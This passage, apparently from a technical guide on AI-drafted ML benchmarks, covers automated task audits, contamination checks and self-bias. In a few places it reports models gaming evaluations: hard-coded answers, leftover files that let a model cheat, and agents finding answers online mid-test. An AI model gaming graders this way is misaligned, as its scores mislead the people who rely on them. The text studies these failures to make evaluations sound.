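Developers originally wrote many of these tests to check one particular code change, but tasks written for evaluation can also have many faults. METR removed or changed close to a third of its purpose-written tasks in January. A serious-fault rate of 15–35% therefore seems a fair baseline for human-written tasks. Reviewers removed only 4% of the tasks in Kaggle-MLE Factory, which may reflect a quicker review as much as better tasks.

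*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest count of faulty tasks. Its tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, is an AI agent that reads a task's files and reports faults. The agent's instructions define a fault as major if most of five imagined experienced developers, given the prompt alone, could not reliably produce a solution that the grader accepts, even with effort. Using Claude Opus 4.7, the tool reported a major fault in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks.

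The 25.7% figure is the auditor's own count, so it depends on how often the auditor is right. Reviewers checked 56 of the major findings by hand, agreeing fully with 73% and at least partly with 91%. Multiplying the figure by these rates would lower it to between 19% and 23%. This correction is rough because the 56 findings came from 12 well-known benchmarks, none of them a medical or safety benchmark, and those two fields account for 38% of the flagged tasks. It also leaves out the faults that the auditor missed, and there were probably many. On SWE-bench Pro, the audit found a major fault in only 12% of tasks, compared with OpenAI's figure of 30%.

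For benchmarks close to ML research, the results vary widely:

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | With a major fault | With only minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Dojo | 200 | 47 | 42 |
| MLR-Bench | 200 | 9 | 40 |
| MLRC-Bench | 8 | 3 | 4 |

The audit found surprisingly few faults in MLR-Bench, whose tasks are workshop calls with no dataset, baseline or metric. The auditor looks for mismatches between the prompt and the grader's requirements, and a vague prompt with an equally broad rubric has none. A low fault rate therefore doesn't mean that the scores measure research ability well.

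### How BenchGuard checks a task

Many faults are hard to see in any single file, because each file makes sense and the problem is that two of them disagree. BenchGuard, which Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, puts the instruction, the reference program, the grader and the environment details into one prompt. The prompt then takes a language model through six phases:

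1. Work out from the instruction what the output should be and which metric applies.
2. Trace the reference program line by line and compare it with the instruction.
3. Trace the grader in the same way, and check that it accepts every valid form of answer.
4. Look for gaps in the instruction. The model ignores details that anyone could discover by opening the data, such as column names, and reports choices that nobody could discover, such as a significance threshold.
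5. Check the environment for missing packages, wrong paths and insufficient resources.
6. Merge duplicates and write the report. Two findings count as one if a single correction would resolve both.

The model assigns each finding to one of four classes (reference solution, grader, instruction or environment) and gives a severity, a confidence level and the lines of code that support the finding. BenchGuard discards findings with a confidence below 0.3, though Tu and colleagues warn that these confidence levels are not calibrated probabilities.

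In the loss-curve task, phase 3 should catch the draft grader that silently drops missing runs. Phase 4 should catch a specification that omits the metric, because the tested model can't infer the metric from the data. The auditing model should not report that the specification leaves out the `final_loss` column, because that column is in `runs.csv`, which the tested model can read.

Tu and colleagues first tried BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped check. They found 12 faults, all of which the benchmark's authors confirmed. One task's instruction says to use `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. Another asks for a list of chemical structures in the standard SMILES notation, but the grader searches the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet".

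In these cases, an automated audit found faults that several rounds of human review had missed. The cases can't be used to estimate how many faults the audit missed, because the audit itself produced the list of 12.

BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allows a better test because experts had independently revised 17 tasks in a set of 50. Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 separate issues. Five models from three developers together identified 20 of the 24 (83.3%), and the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 (54.2%). Auditing all 50 tasks with all five models cost $14.38 and took under 12 minutes.

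The five models also produced 383 findings, including duplicates, or nearly eight per task. Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 that matched no expert revision in under an hour, about 13 seconds each. They judged 24 of these to be strong candidates, covering five distinct problems. An evaluator could read fewer findings by keeping only those that at least three models share, but that rule recovers 11 of the 24 issues experts identified, fewer than Opus 4.6 found alone.

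### How much an audit catches

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, proposed corrections to 22 of them. Four of those needed only routine maintenance. Wang and colleagues identified 21 separate faults in the other 18 and compared them with the findings of their own audit, done without using the corrections. For this audit, the agent also read logs of earlier attempts at the tasks. It didn't have such logs when it audited the 34,285 tasks.

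Two numbers summarise the comparison. *Recall* is the share of known faults that the audit found, and *precision* is the share of its findings that match a known fault. The audit made 24 findings on the corrected tasks, and 14 of them had the same cause as one of the maintainers' corrections:

- recall = 14/21 = 66.7%
- precision = 14/24 = 58.3%

Counting partial matches raises these to 81.0% and 70.8%.

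A finding that matches no correction may still be right, since the maintainers may have overlooked the fault. The audit also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers had not changed. Wang and colleagues checked seven of these tasks by hand. Of the 11 findings on those seven, they judged eight right, one partly right and two wrong. One of the real faults was that a PyTorch task never specifies how to preprocess the images.

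The audit found nine of the 10 faults in instructions, but only three of seven in graders and two of four in environments. These numbers are small, but some of the missed faults matter a great deal for a drafted task. Files left in one container let a model cheat, and one grader accepted software built with `make` but rejected valid builds made with a different standard tool.

The audit's instructions may explain why it missed the leftover files. They define a finding as a gap between what the prompt says and what the tests require, and a leaked answer creates no such gap. BenchGuard's list of 14 kinds of fault has no entry for leaked answers either.

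Both tools could miss the random data split in the loss-curve task for the same reason. The specification is clear and the grader computes the stated metric correctly, so the task has no fault by these criteria. An audit therefore can't replace the eighth test, the search for unintended ways to get a high score.

### What remains in 100 drafted tasks

Suppose an author model drafts 100 tasks, and 30 of them have one serious fault each, the rate OpenAI estimates for SWE-bench Pro. An audit with 66.7% recall and 58.3% precision would report about 34 faults, of which 20 would be real, and would miss the other 10 faulty tasks.

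A person would have to read more than that, because the 58.3% covers only tasks with known faults, and an auditor also reports problems in sound tasks. Over all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, the audit reported at least 39 findings, or about 44 per 100 tasks.

The table below compares several audits. It assumes that a person judges every finding correctly and removes every task with a confirmed fault.

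| Audit | Findings to read | Faulty tasks found | Faulty tasks missed | Faulty share of the tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30% |
| BenchGuard with Opus 4.6 | 132 | 16 | 14 | 17% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit with logs | At least 44 | 20 | 10 | 13% |
| BenchGuard with five models | 766 | 25 | 5 | 7% |

These rates come from different benchmarks, so the table doesn't rank the tools. On BIXBench, where both tools used Opus 4.6, Wang and colleagues report that Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 of the 24 issues, only slightly more than the 13 that Tu and colleagues reported for BenchGuard.

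The result also depends heavily on the quality of the drafts. If 60 of the 100 tasks were faulty, an audit with a recall of 66.7% would miss 20 of them. After removing the other 40, the researcher would have 60 tasks, a third of them faulty. The audit would have worked equally well in both cases, but the second benchmark would be no better than SWE-bench Pro.

The estimates of recall are probably too high as well, because they count only faults that somebody has found. The overlap between two searches gives an estimate of how many faults both missed, much as ecologists estimate a fish population from two catches. On Terminal-Bench 2, the maintainers found 21 faults and the audit found 22 that either matched a correction or passed the hand check, with 14 in common. If the two searches were independent, the total would be about 21 × 22 / 14 = 33. Together they found 29, so both would have missed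 about four. But the searches were probably not independent, since a missing file name is easier for anyone to spot than a subtle error in a grader. Both therefore likely missed more than four.

### Using submissions to write new tests

An audit that reads only the task has to anticipate how solutions will go wrong. TestJack, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *TESTJACK*, starts from submissions that have already passed a coding benchmark's tests and checks whether they deserved to pass. It works like this:

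1. An AI agent sets up three copies of the code: one with the submission, one with the reference solution and one unchanged.
2. It breaks the task description into separate requirements and marks which ones the existing tests cover.
3. It examines the submission for code that the tests never run, hard-coded answers and other defects.
4. For each suspected defect, it writes a new test. The agent keeps the test only if the reference solution passes it and the submission fails it.
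5. A second agent compares each new test with the task description and rejects any that demands something the description doesn't ask for.

If a submission fails at least one of the remaining tests, TestJack counts it as refuted.

In the loss-curve task, the faulty draft grader would reward a submission that left out the five runs that went wrong. The agent could write a test that counts the predictions. The reference solution would pass with 50, and the submission would fail with 45. The researcher can then add this test to the grader permanently.

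Yao and colleagues applied TestJack to 4,487 passing submissions from six recent models on five benchmarks, and it refuted 34.4% of them. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, where both the tasks and the tests were written from scratch. Writing tests specifically for an evaluation evidently doesn't guarantee that they check enough.

On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues also had an agent write extra tests from the task alone, before it saw any submissions. These tests caught only 13.4% of the submissions that the full audit refuted. This is a good reason to audit AI-drafted tasks again after the first real attempts, even if they looked sound beforehand.

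The full audit costs about $9 per submission, calculated from the costs Yao and colleagues report. A cheaper version audits a few submissions in depth and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It caught 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit refuted, at 15% of the cost, but about half of the submissions it refuted had survived the full audit. Yao and colleagues attribute these disagreements mainly to ambiguous task descriptions. A person should therefore read such a test before it changes anyone's score.

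The 34.4% is again an auditor's own count, because models both wrote and approved the tests, but it is easier to check than most such counts because each refutation comes with a test that anyone can run. TestJack also relies on a correct reference solution. If the reference ignores a requirement, it will fail any valid test of that requirement, and the agent will discard the test. This could easily happen when the author model wrote both the specification and the reference. TestJack was built for pass/fail tasks, so in ML research it is better suited to checking requirements, such as one prediction per run, than to checking whether a score of 0.08 is deserved.

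### Whether auditors share the author model's blind spots

A model that misunderstands a metric when writing a grader may miss the resulting error when it audits that grader, and a closely related model might miss it too. The audits above can't test this directly because people, not models, wrote or selected most of the tasks. A direct test would have several models draft tasks, ask experts to find the faults, and compare how well each model audits its own tasks and those of the others.

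There is some indirect evidence that models miss the same faults. On BIXBench, the five models individually missed between 46% and 67% of the 24 issues. If their misses were independent, all five would miss the same issue about 5% of the time:

0.54 × 0.63 × 0.50 × 0.46 × 0.67 ≈ 0.05

That would be about one issue in 24, but all five models missed four. With so few issues, some of the difference could be chance. Some faults may also be hard for any reader, human or model, to find. Three of the four issues got at least a partial match, but no model even partially matched the fourth, an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio".

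Models from the same developer also tended to report similar problems. Tu and colleagues found that two Claude models produced 30 of the 36 findings about graders that ignore randomness, while two Gemini models produced none. Only GPT-5.4 reported model judges that were biased towards one way of solving the task. Many of these findings are unconfirmed, so the counts show what each model tends to look for, not how often it is right.

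On ScienceAgentBench, four of the five models missed a fault listed as test data contamination, even when they could see an agent's solution to the task. The label presumably means that test data had mixed with the training data. Such faults are a serious concern in ML tasks because they can raise scores without causing an error.

TestJack has a rule that could hide a shared mistake. When the task description doesn't state a requirement outright and most of the tested models don't meet it, TestJack treats this as a flaw in the description and doesn't refute their submissions. This is usually fair, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may all misread a task in the same way.

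It therefore makes sense to use at least one auditor from a different developer than the model that wrote the task. On BIXBench, adding four other models to Opus 4.6 found seven more issues. A person still has to find the faults that every model misses.

### What experts still have to judge

An expert has to decide whether an audit finding is really a fault. In one BIXBench task, the reference program drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five auditing models reported this as serious, but the experts who revised the benchmark had not changed it. Tu and colleagues suggest that the program's author probably had a good methodological reason for dropping the samples. Only a person who knows the experiment can say whether the removal was justified and whether the tested model needed to be told about it.

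An expert also needs to choose the correction, because an auditor that has read the reference solution can recommend putting its method into the specification. The loss-curve reference groups runs by learning-rate schedule, and the specification deliberately omits that this helps. BenchGuard's prompt tells the model to attribute a problem to the instruction whenever it could lie in either the instruction or the reference. The model might well report the grouping as an undocumented choice and recommend adding it, which would give away a finding worth 20 percentage points of the score.

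Similar advice would be right for a BIXBench task in which the reference analysis adjusts for the patients' sex. The instruction doesn't mention this adjustment, but the expected answer depends on it. The tested model has to reproduce one particular number in that task, whereas the loss-curve grader rewards any method that predicts accurately.

Experts make mistakes when correcting questions too. For another BIXBench question, they added an instruction to report the answer as a decimal rather than a percentage, although the grader already accepted both.

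The hardest judgment is whether the task measures what the laboratory wants to know. An auditor can't tell that the random split is a fault without being told that the predictions should work for new configurations. The researcher can state this purpose in a sentence and include it with the other files, so that the auditor can check the split against it.

Two precautions make the expert's review more reliable. OpenAI had its engineers form their own view of each task before reading the automated analysis, so that it was less likely to sway them. The other precaution is to read some tasks that the auditor did not flag. Suppose the auditor flags 35 of the 100 drafted tasks, and 10 of the other 65 are faulty. An expert who reads 15 of those 65, chosen at random, has a 94% chance of reading at least one faulty task, and will read two or three on average. If the expert finds more than three, the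 audit has probably missed more than expected, and someone should read the remaining 50.

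## Checking that a generated task is new to the models it will test

An audit compares a task's files with each other, so it can't show whether the tested model has seen the task before. This is a particular worry with drafted tasks because the author model draws on its training data, and the tested model was probably trained on much of the same material. A drafted task can be a reworded version of a well-known problem even if its title, data and column names are new.

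### Three kinds of resemblance

Almost every research task resembles something public, but not every resemblance spoils it.

In the worst case, the task itself is public. Someone has posted the 200 loss curves with their final losses, or the notebook that predicts them, and a tested model can get a high score by recalling the post. In a milder case, only the method is public. For example, a paper about other models might show that jointly fitting runs that share a schedule improves predictions. This can spoil the task to varying degrees, but the tested model would still have to see that the method applies and get it working, which is also part of a human researcher's job. In the mildest case, which does no harm, only the topic is familiar, because many papers discuss how loss falls during training.

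In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a *semantic duplicate* of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item, however different the wording. They trained Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points, whether the duplicates were exact or semantic. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed accuracy.

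The gains were just as large on the other half of MuSR, whose problems had no duplicates in the training set. A laboratory therefore shouldn't train a model on most of the tasks a pipeline drafts and keep the rest for evaluation, because the model could improve on the held-back tasks without seeing any of them and without getting better at research in general.

These were short problems, and having seen a duplicate probably helps a model less on a task that takes hours of engineering. The amount of exposure also matters. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) contrasts a model that has seen three maths questions of one type with a model that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next question, while the second can complete a familiar pattern.

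### How repetitive generated ideas are

Language models often repeat themselves when asked for research ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) describes an experiment that generated 4,000 ideas on each topic and counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding (a list of numbers representing the whole text) had a similarity above 0.8 with that of any earlier idea. Only 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates.

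Newer models have the same problem. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 300 ideas sampled independently from Claude amounted to only 56.5 effectively distinct ones. Asking for ideas in batches increased variety, but 81.7% of the batched ideas still had a near-duplicate. Using a different model to generate ideas may not help much, because ideas from Claude and Gemini clustered around the same few concepts in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

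Repetition reduces a benchmark's effective size. If 100 drafted tasks are really 20 tasks in five versions each, their average score is about as uncertain as an average over 20 tasks, and its error bars should be 2.2 times as wide as those for 100 independent tasks. Repetition could also cause contamination. Many pipelines use models to draft training tasks, and if those models keep drafting tasks from the same ideas, some of the training tasks will be semantic duplicates of the evaluation tasks.

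A model can repeat its own ideas without repeating the literature, and the evidence on how much models repeat the literature is mixed. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) reports considerable plagiarism in generated research documents. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals on automated research restated earlier papers less than human papers from 2026 did. The difference was mainly in the approach and research plan, while the problems and motivations were about as familiar in both groups. The model had access to the earlier papers, which may have helped it avoid repeating them.

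Generated questions can be less likely than human-written ones to have appeared in a model's training data. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write questions on mathematics and language understanding. They compared each model's ranking on these questions with its ranking on two public human-written benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro. Models tended to do better on questions they had written themselves, a bias covered in the next section. But a few ranked lower on nearly all the generated sets, including those by other models, than on the public benchmarks.

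Yuan and colleagues suspected that these models had trained on the human-written benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. They checked with ConStat, which predicts a model's score on the human-written benchmark from its scores on the generated ones and treats an actual score significantly above the prediction as contamination. It flagged DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B on both subjects, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on language understanding.

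This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. ConStat assumes the generated questions are uncontaminated, so it might also flag a model that does unusually badly on them for a reason other than contamination. Any newly written set of questions, whether by a person or a model, would also have an advantage over benchmarks that were already public.

### Searching for a public solution

The first check is to search for the data, the question and the method separately. Pipelines often automate part of this search by looking for shared text. *Tmax* (2026) flags a generated task if it shares any 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark's task descriptions, and finds no such overlap with the two benchmarks it checks.

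That result rules out copied text but very little else. Spiesberger and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to pairs they had already identified as duplicates. It removed 6.1% for CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and 0.1% for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single published filter removed more than 6.5%. For example, one MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, and the training data contained another program that does the same job with different wording and variable names.

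Comparing meanings works better than matching text alone. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) adds a search for near-duplicates and a semantic assessment to the text match when it compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items. However, someone who reads only the first few search results could easily miss a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the closest match was a semantic duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, but 75.9% had at least one semantic duplicate among the top 100 matches in each dataset.

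They could also search the training data. For most tested models, evaluators can search only the web, and finding nothing there is weak evidence that a task is new.

Evaluators can also compare a tested model's finished work with public solutions. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* reports such a comparison for tasks from MLE-bench, using 1,350 public solutions. A pair of generated and public solutions was flagged if it was more similar on each of two measures than 95% of pairs of unrelated human solutions. None of the 924,750 pairs was flagged. If the generated code resembled human code as much as unrelated human solutions resemble each other, at least 2,000 pairs would be expected to be flagged by chance, so the absence of flags suggests that the model's coding style is different. The test would probably still catch copied code, but it provides little evidence about borrowed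 ideas.

*MLE-STAR* (2025) comes closer to checking for shared ideas by having Gemini 2.5 Pro compare solutions with Kaggle discussions. Gemini judged the solutions sufficiently novel in all 75 comparisons, but these covered only seven competitions, and the prompt was only to say whether the solution and the discussion were similar.

### Asking the tested model before it runs anything

The researcher can give the tested model the task specification but no tools, and ask it to propose a method and predict the result. If the model answers poorly, it probably hasn't memorised the solution. A good answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have either recalled the method or worked it out.

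Details that the specification doesn't contain are more informative. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task in which the model has to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't mention vocal ranges, but the hidden tests check them. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four ranges from the hidden tests.

A musician could roughly guess those ranges, so one example isn't conclusive. But with the same probe, Kimi K3.1 Pro's answers appeared to contain hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for the earlier Kimi K3. Unless the newer model is far better at guessing, it has probably seen some of the tests. An AI judge counted these cases, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

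Base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, sometimes recite nearly whole test sets. After answering one question, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with other questions from the same benchmark. It wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval's programming problems this way, with their reference solutions, and in one case reproduced a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 9.1%. Checking for this kind of recitation is most useful after a benchmark has been public for a while, since a new task has no public file to recite.

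For *MLE-bench* (2024), OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o did better on competitions that were more likely to have been in its training data. It calculated the average probability that GPT-4o's base model gave to each token of a competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, since text from the training data usually gets higher probabilities. GPT-4o did no better on competitions whose text got higher probabilities. Outside evaluators rarely have access to these probabilities, and the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes probes of this kind as noisy and contested.

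Another approach is to compare the solution a model writes in one go with the one it reaches by running code and revising. If the model were reciting a remembered solution, feedback would add little. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* reports that feedback helped substantially, which is evidence against the model having recalled the whole solution. However, a model that remembered only the winning strategy would still need feedback to implement it.

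### Changing the task and comparing scores

A model's score alone doesn't usually reveal contamination. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% across six benchmarks. Replacing some of those examples with three copies of the benchmarks raised the average to 53.3%. But a third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, reached 61.2%, so 53.3% would not have looked suspicious.

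Comparing a model's scores on two versions of a task can help show whether it relies on recognising the task. For MLE-bench, OpenAI rewrote all 75 competition descriptions by hand to remove the names and any mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals, which is good evidence that it wasn't relying on recognising the descriptions. It might still have recognised the data, which OpenAI didn't change. GPT-4's base model, for example, could continue the table from Kaggle's Titanic competition after seeing a few rows. OpenAI also didn't guarantee that the result would hold for later models.

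More recent models have done worse on a tougher version of this test. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

To avoid contamination, DeepSWE used tasks written from scratch, and their solutions were never contributed to the public repositories, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Models' lower scores on the changed tasks mean either that these precautions stopped working or that the changes made the tasks harder. Testing a model trained before DeepSWE came out would help to separate the two explanations. If that model loses as many points, the changed tasks are probably just harder.

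A stronger test is to change the task so that the remembered answer is wrong. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* summarises a report in which Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict a rule in the hidden tests. Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule, which extra difficulty can't easily explain.

### Using material newer than the model

A model can't have trained on a task that didn't exist when it was trained. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that continuously collects new software tasks from GitHub, where developers report problems as issues and submit fixes as pull requests. From about 450,000 pull requests, the pipeline selects those that fix a single issue and add or change tests. A language model writes the installation instructions, and the pipeline then runs the tests before and after the human fix. It keeps a task only if at least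 one test fails before the fix and all of those tests pass afterwards. This produced 21,336 tasks. The public leaderboard marks any result that includes issues older than the model's release.

The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified but only 21.3% of SWE-rebench's tasks from March and April 2025. Contamination could explain the difference, but so could defects in the new tasks, which nobody checked by hand. Comparing the March version with the earlier December version is more informative, because faulty tasks should hurt both about equally. The March version scored 4.5 points higher on SWE-bench Verified but 0.6 points lower on the new tasks, so part of its advantage on SWE-bench Verified may have come from familiarity with the benchmark.

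*TML-Bench* (2026) uses only Kaggle competitions that started after the training cut-off of every model it tests. It also disables internet access, because an agent with a browser can find an answer during the test even if it never saw one in training. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that coding agents often find answers this way.

Comparing older and newer tasks can mislead if they differ in difficulty. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) asks agents to rediscover the findings of published ML papers. Its subgroup results imply that an agent using GPT-5 averaged 44 points on the 18 tasks from before the model's cut-off and 30 on the 12 later ones. Part of this gap comes from difficulty rather than contamination, because six of the earlier tasks were easy and only one of the later ones was. If the later tasks had the same mix of difficulty as the earlier ones, the agent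 would average 38 on them. The remaining gap comes from the medium tasks, and the agent scored higher on the later hard tasks than on the earlier ones. FIRE-Bench concludes that there is no consistent advantage for older papers, although groups this small could hide a moderate one.

A task's recent date is weaker evidence that it is new when a model invented the task, so the source material has to be new. In SWE-rebench, people wrote the issues and fixes after the models' training ended. But a model that drafts a task today without a new source document draws on material from before its own training cut-off, and the tested model may have been trained on all of it.

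Sometimes only old sources are available. *AgentGA* (2026), which uses public Kaggle competitions, says its scores reflect whatever public knowledge the models already have. It compares agents built on the same model, so that they have the same potential exposure to the competitions. This is a reasonable way to compare agent designs, but it can't show how well the model would do on a new problem.

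### Leaks while the task is being written

A task can stop being new between drafting and testing. METR's warnings about chat histories and public repositories matter even more for a drafting pipeline, which sends files to the author model's host with every repair. Trial runs also send the specification to the tested model's developer. The safest option is to run an open-weight author model on the laboratory's own computers. Otherwise, the laboratory needs terms that forbid training on its data and limit how long the host keeps logs. It should also record which service received which files and when, so it knows which later models might have trained on them.

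Task builders can't rely on model developers' filters to catch leaked test data. Spiesberger and colleagues found that one of Olmo 3's training datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark. The Olmo team had run standard decontamination and reported scores on that benchmark. The team has since corrected the error.

Many benchmark authors put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file. Developers who cooperate can exclude any document that contains it from their training data, and a later model that can complete the string was probably trained on the files. The marker doesn't survive paraphrasing, and an author model may delete it while repairing a script. The pipeline should therefore add the marker after the last repair and confirm that every file has it. Using a different string in each copy of the task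 would also show which copy leaked.

### Checking the loss-curve task

The 200 runs have never left the laboratory, so a search for the data should find nothing. A search for the method will find plenty. The obvious approach is to fit a power law to each curve:

L(t) = c + a·t^(−b)

Here L(t) is the loss at step t, c is the level the loss approaches, and a and b set how it falls. The drafted baseline, a straight line on logarithmic axes, is the special case where c = 0. The task therefore combines private data with a partly public method.

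The researcher can estimate how much this matters by implementing the public method exactly as published and scoring it. Suppose that on the corrected data split the constant guess still has an error of 0.10, the notebook's solution 0.05, the tested model 0.08 and the full power law 0.09. With the constant guess as the baseline, the tested model closes 40% of the gap and the power law closes 20%, so anyone who remembers the formula could get half of the tested model's score. If the researcher makes the power law the baseline instead, the tested model scores (0.09 − 0.08) / (0.09 − 0.05) = 25%, which counts only its improvement on the known method.

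When asked for a method, the tested model will almost certainly suggest a power law, which reveals very little about whether it has seen the task. It may also suggest grouping the runs by schedule, but the data has a column of schedules, so this could be either recall or good judgment. If the model can identify which configurations went wrong, the task has probably leaked.

The researcher could also shuffle the schedule column so that grouping no longer helps. A tested model that tries its ideas on the 150 finished runs should notice this and drop the grouping, while one following a remembered recipe may keep it. This is a better variant than disguising the curves as measurements of something else, such as wear in machine parts. The disguise would take away knowledge about training that any researcher is entitled to use, so a lower score wouldn't prove that the model had relied on recall.

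The researcher should repeat the questions and the shuffled variant for each new model tested, because a clean result for one model doesn't show that the task is new to another.

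## Keeping the tasks from favouring what models already do well

A sound, new task can still favour some models over others. If a laboratory asks an author model to propose tasks from the laboratory's old training logs, the model may pick problems it has learned to approach, and a tested model with similar training will have learned to approach them too. *Self-bias* is how much higher a model scores on tasks it wrote than on tasks others wrote.

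If a pipeline keeps only the tasks that some current model can run or solve, the benchmark drifts towards work that models already do well. This raises every model's score, so comparing the models won't reveal the drift.

### Self-bias in questions and answers

One model's questions may be harder than another's, so Yuan and colleagues define self-bias using a relative score:

relative score = the model's accuracy / the average accuracy of a set of reference models

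self-bias = relative score on the model's own questions − relative score on human-written questions

The seven models that wrote questions had an average self-bias of 0.103 on mathematics and 0.058 on language understanding. Suppose a model and the reference models all average 60% on the human-written questions, so the model's relative score is 1. With a self-bias of 0.103, the model would score about 66% on its own questions if the reference models still averaged 60% on them.

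Yuan and colleagues then measured three possible causes separately, using OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators:

| Cause | Test | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the answer key | Human-written questions with the model's own answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | The model's questions, which o3-mini reworded and answered | 0.025 | 0.008 |
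| Wording | Human-written questions that the model reworded | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The three effects overlap, since on mathematics they add up to 0.137, more than the total of 0.103. Wrong answers clearly have the largest effect. When an author model gets a problem wrong, it puts the wrong answer in the key. It often makes the same mistake when tested and gets credit for it, while a model that solves the problem correctly loses the mark. o3-mini judged about 12% of the answers in the generated keys to be wrong.

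The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would make fewer mistakes on questions at this level. But they would presumably still make such mistakes on problems near the limit of their ability, which are the problems an evaluation needs.

### Self-bias in translation

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied a case with no answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with little training data: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the author of each text scored the translations. The researchers converted the scores into ranks, where 1 is best, and compared the rank each model gave itself with the average rank from the other two:

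| Model | Rank from itself | Rank from the other two | Difference | Difference with an independent scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.48 | −0.26 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.22 | 1.52 | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.12 | 1.67 | −0.55 | −0.09 |

Each model ranked itself first. The other two models may have their own biases, so the differences show how much each model favours itself relative to its peers, not how far its ranking is from the truth.

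For the last column, Xu and colleagues scored the translations with a separate metric, so only the choice of texts could favour the author. This removed most of Claude's advantage, which had therefore come mainly from Claude's scoring, but most of GPT-4.1's advantage remained.

The researchers also found that texts were easier to translate when a model wrote them together with a reference translation than when it wrote only the texts, probably because the model avoided sentences that it couldn't translate itself. Gemini's average error on Bemba fell from 8.5 to 2.7 on the independent metric, though GPT-4.1's and Claude's fell by only 0.6 and 0.2. Yet self-bias on Bemba was about as large when the models wrote only the texts. Writing the two together therefore seems to contribute more to general drift than to self-bias, since it doesn't seem to have given the model that wrote the texts a clear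 extra advantage over the other models.

Some of the advantage came from defective texts. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara repeated phrases over and over, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. A fault in a generated task can therefore help the model that generated the task.

Self-bias was smaller when the models wrote in English. In a test with open-ended chat prompts, Xu and colleagues describe it as near zero for English and Korean. This holds for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the others ranked it, about the same gap as in Bemba. The three models also mostly agreed on the order of three weaker open-weight models. Self-bias therefore matters most when an evaluation has to distinguish models of similar ability, as evaluations of the leading models usually do.

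### Which parts carry over to ML research tasks

Neither study tested ML tasks with executable graders. Some causes of self-bias probably matter much less there, and others could matter more.

Wrong answers should matter less when the grader's true values come from real data, as in the loss-curve task. But the author model can still gain an advantage from choices it makes and leaves unstated. In the earlier case where the specification omits the metric, an author model that usually uses mean absolute error will write it into the grader and also default to it when tested, while another model that defaults to squared error loses most of its score.

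Computing the score with a program also removes bias in scoring. That bias returns if a model judges a written report, and Claude's result suggests that it can then make up the larger part of the overall bias.

The choice of problem could matter more for ML research tasks than it did for Yuan and colleagues. Their author models wrote questions for fixed topics, such as algebra, so they had little room to favour subjects they were strong in. An author model that proposes ML research tasks chooses the topic, dataset, metric and baseline.

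Models in these pipelines normally write a task together with its solution, so the effect on difficulty that Xu and colleagues found is likely to occur here too. A model that has to supply a working reference solution will probably propose a task it can solve.

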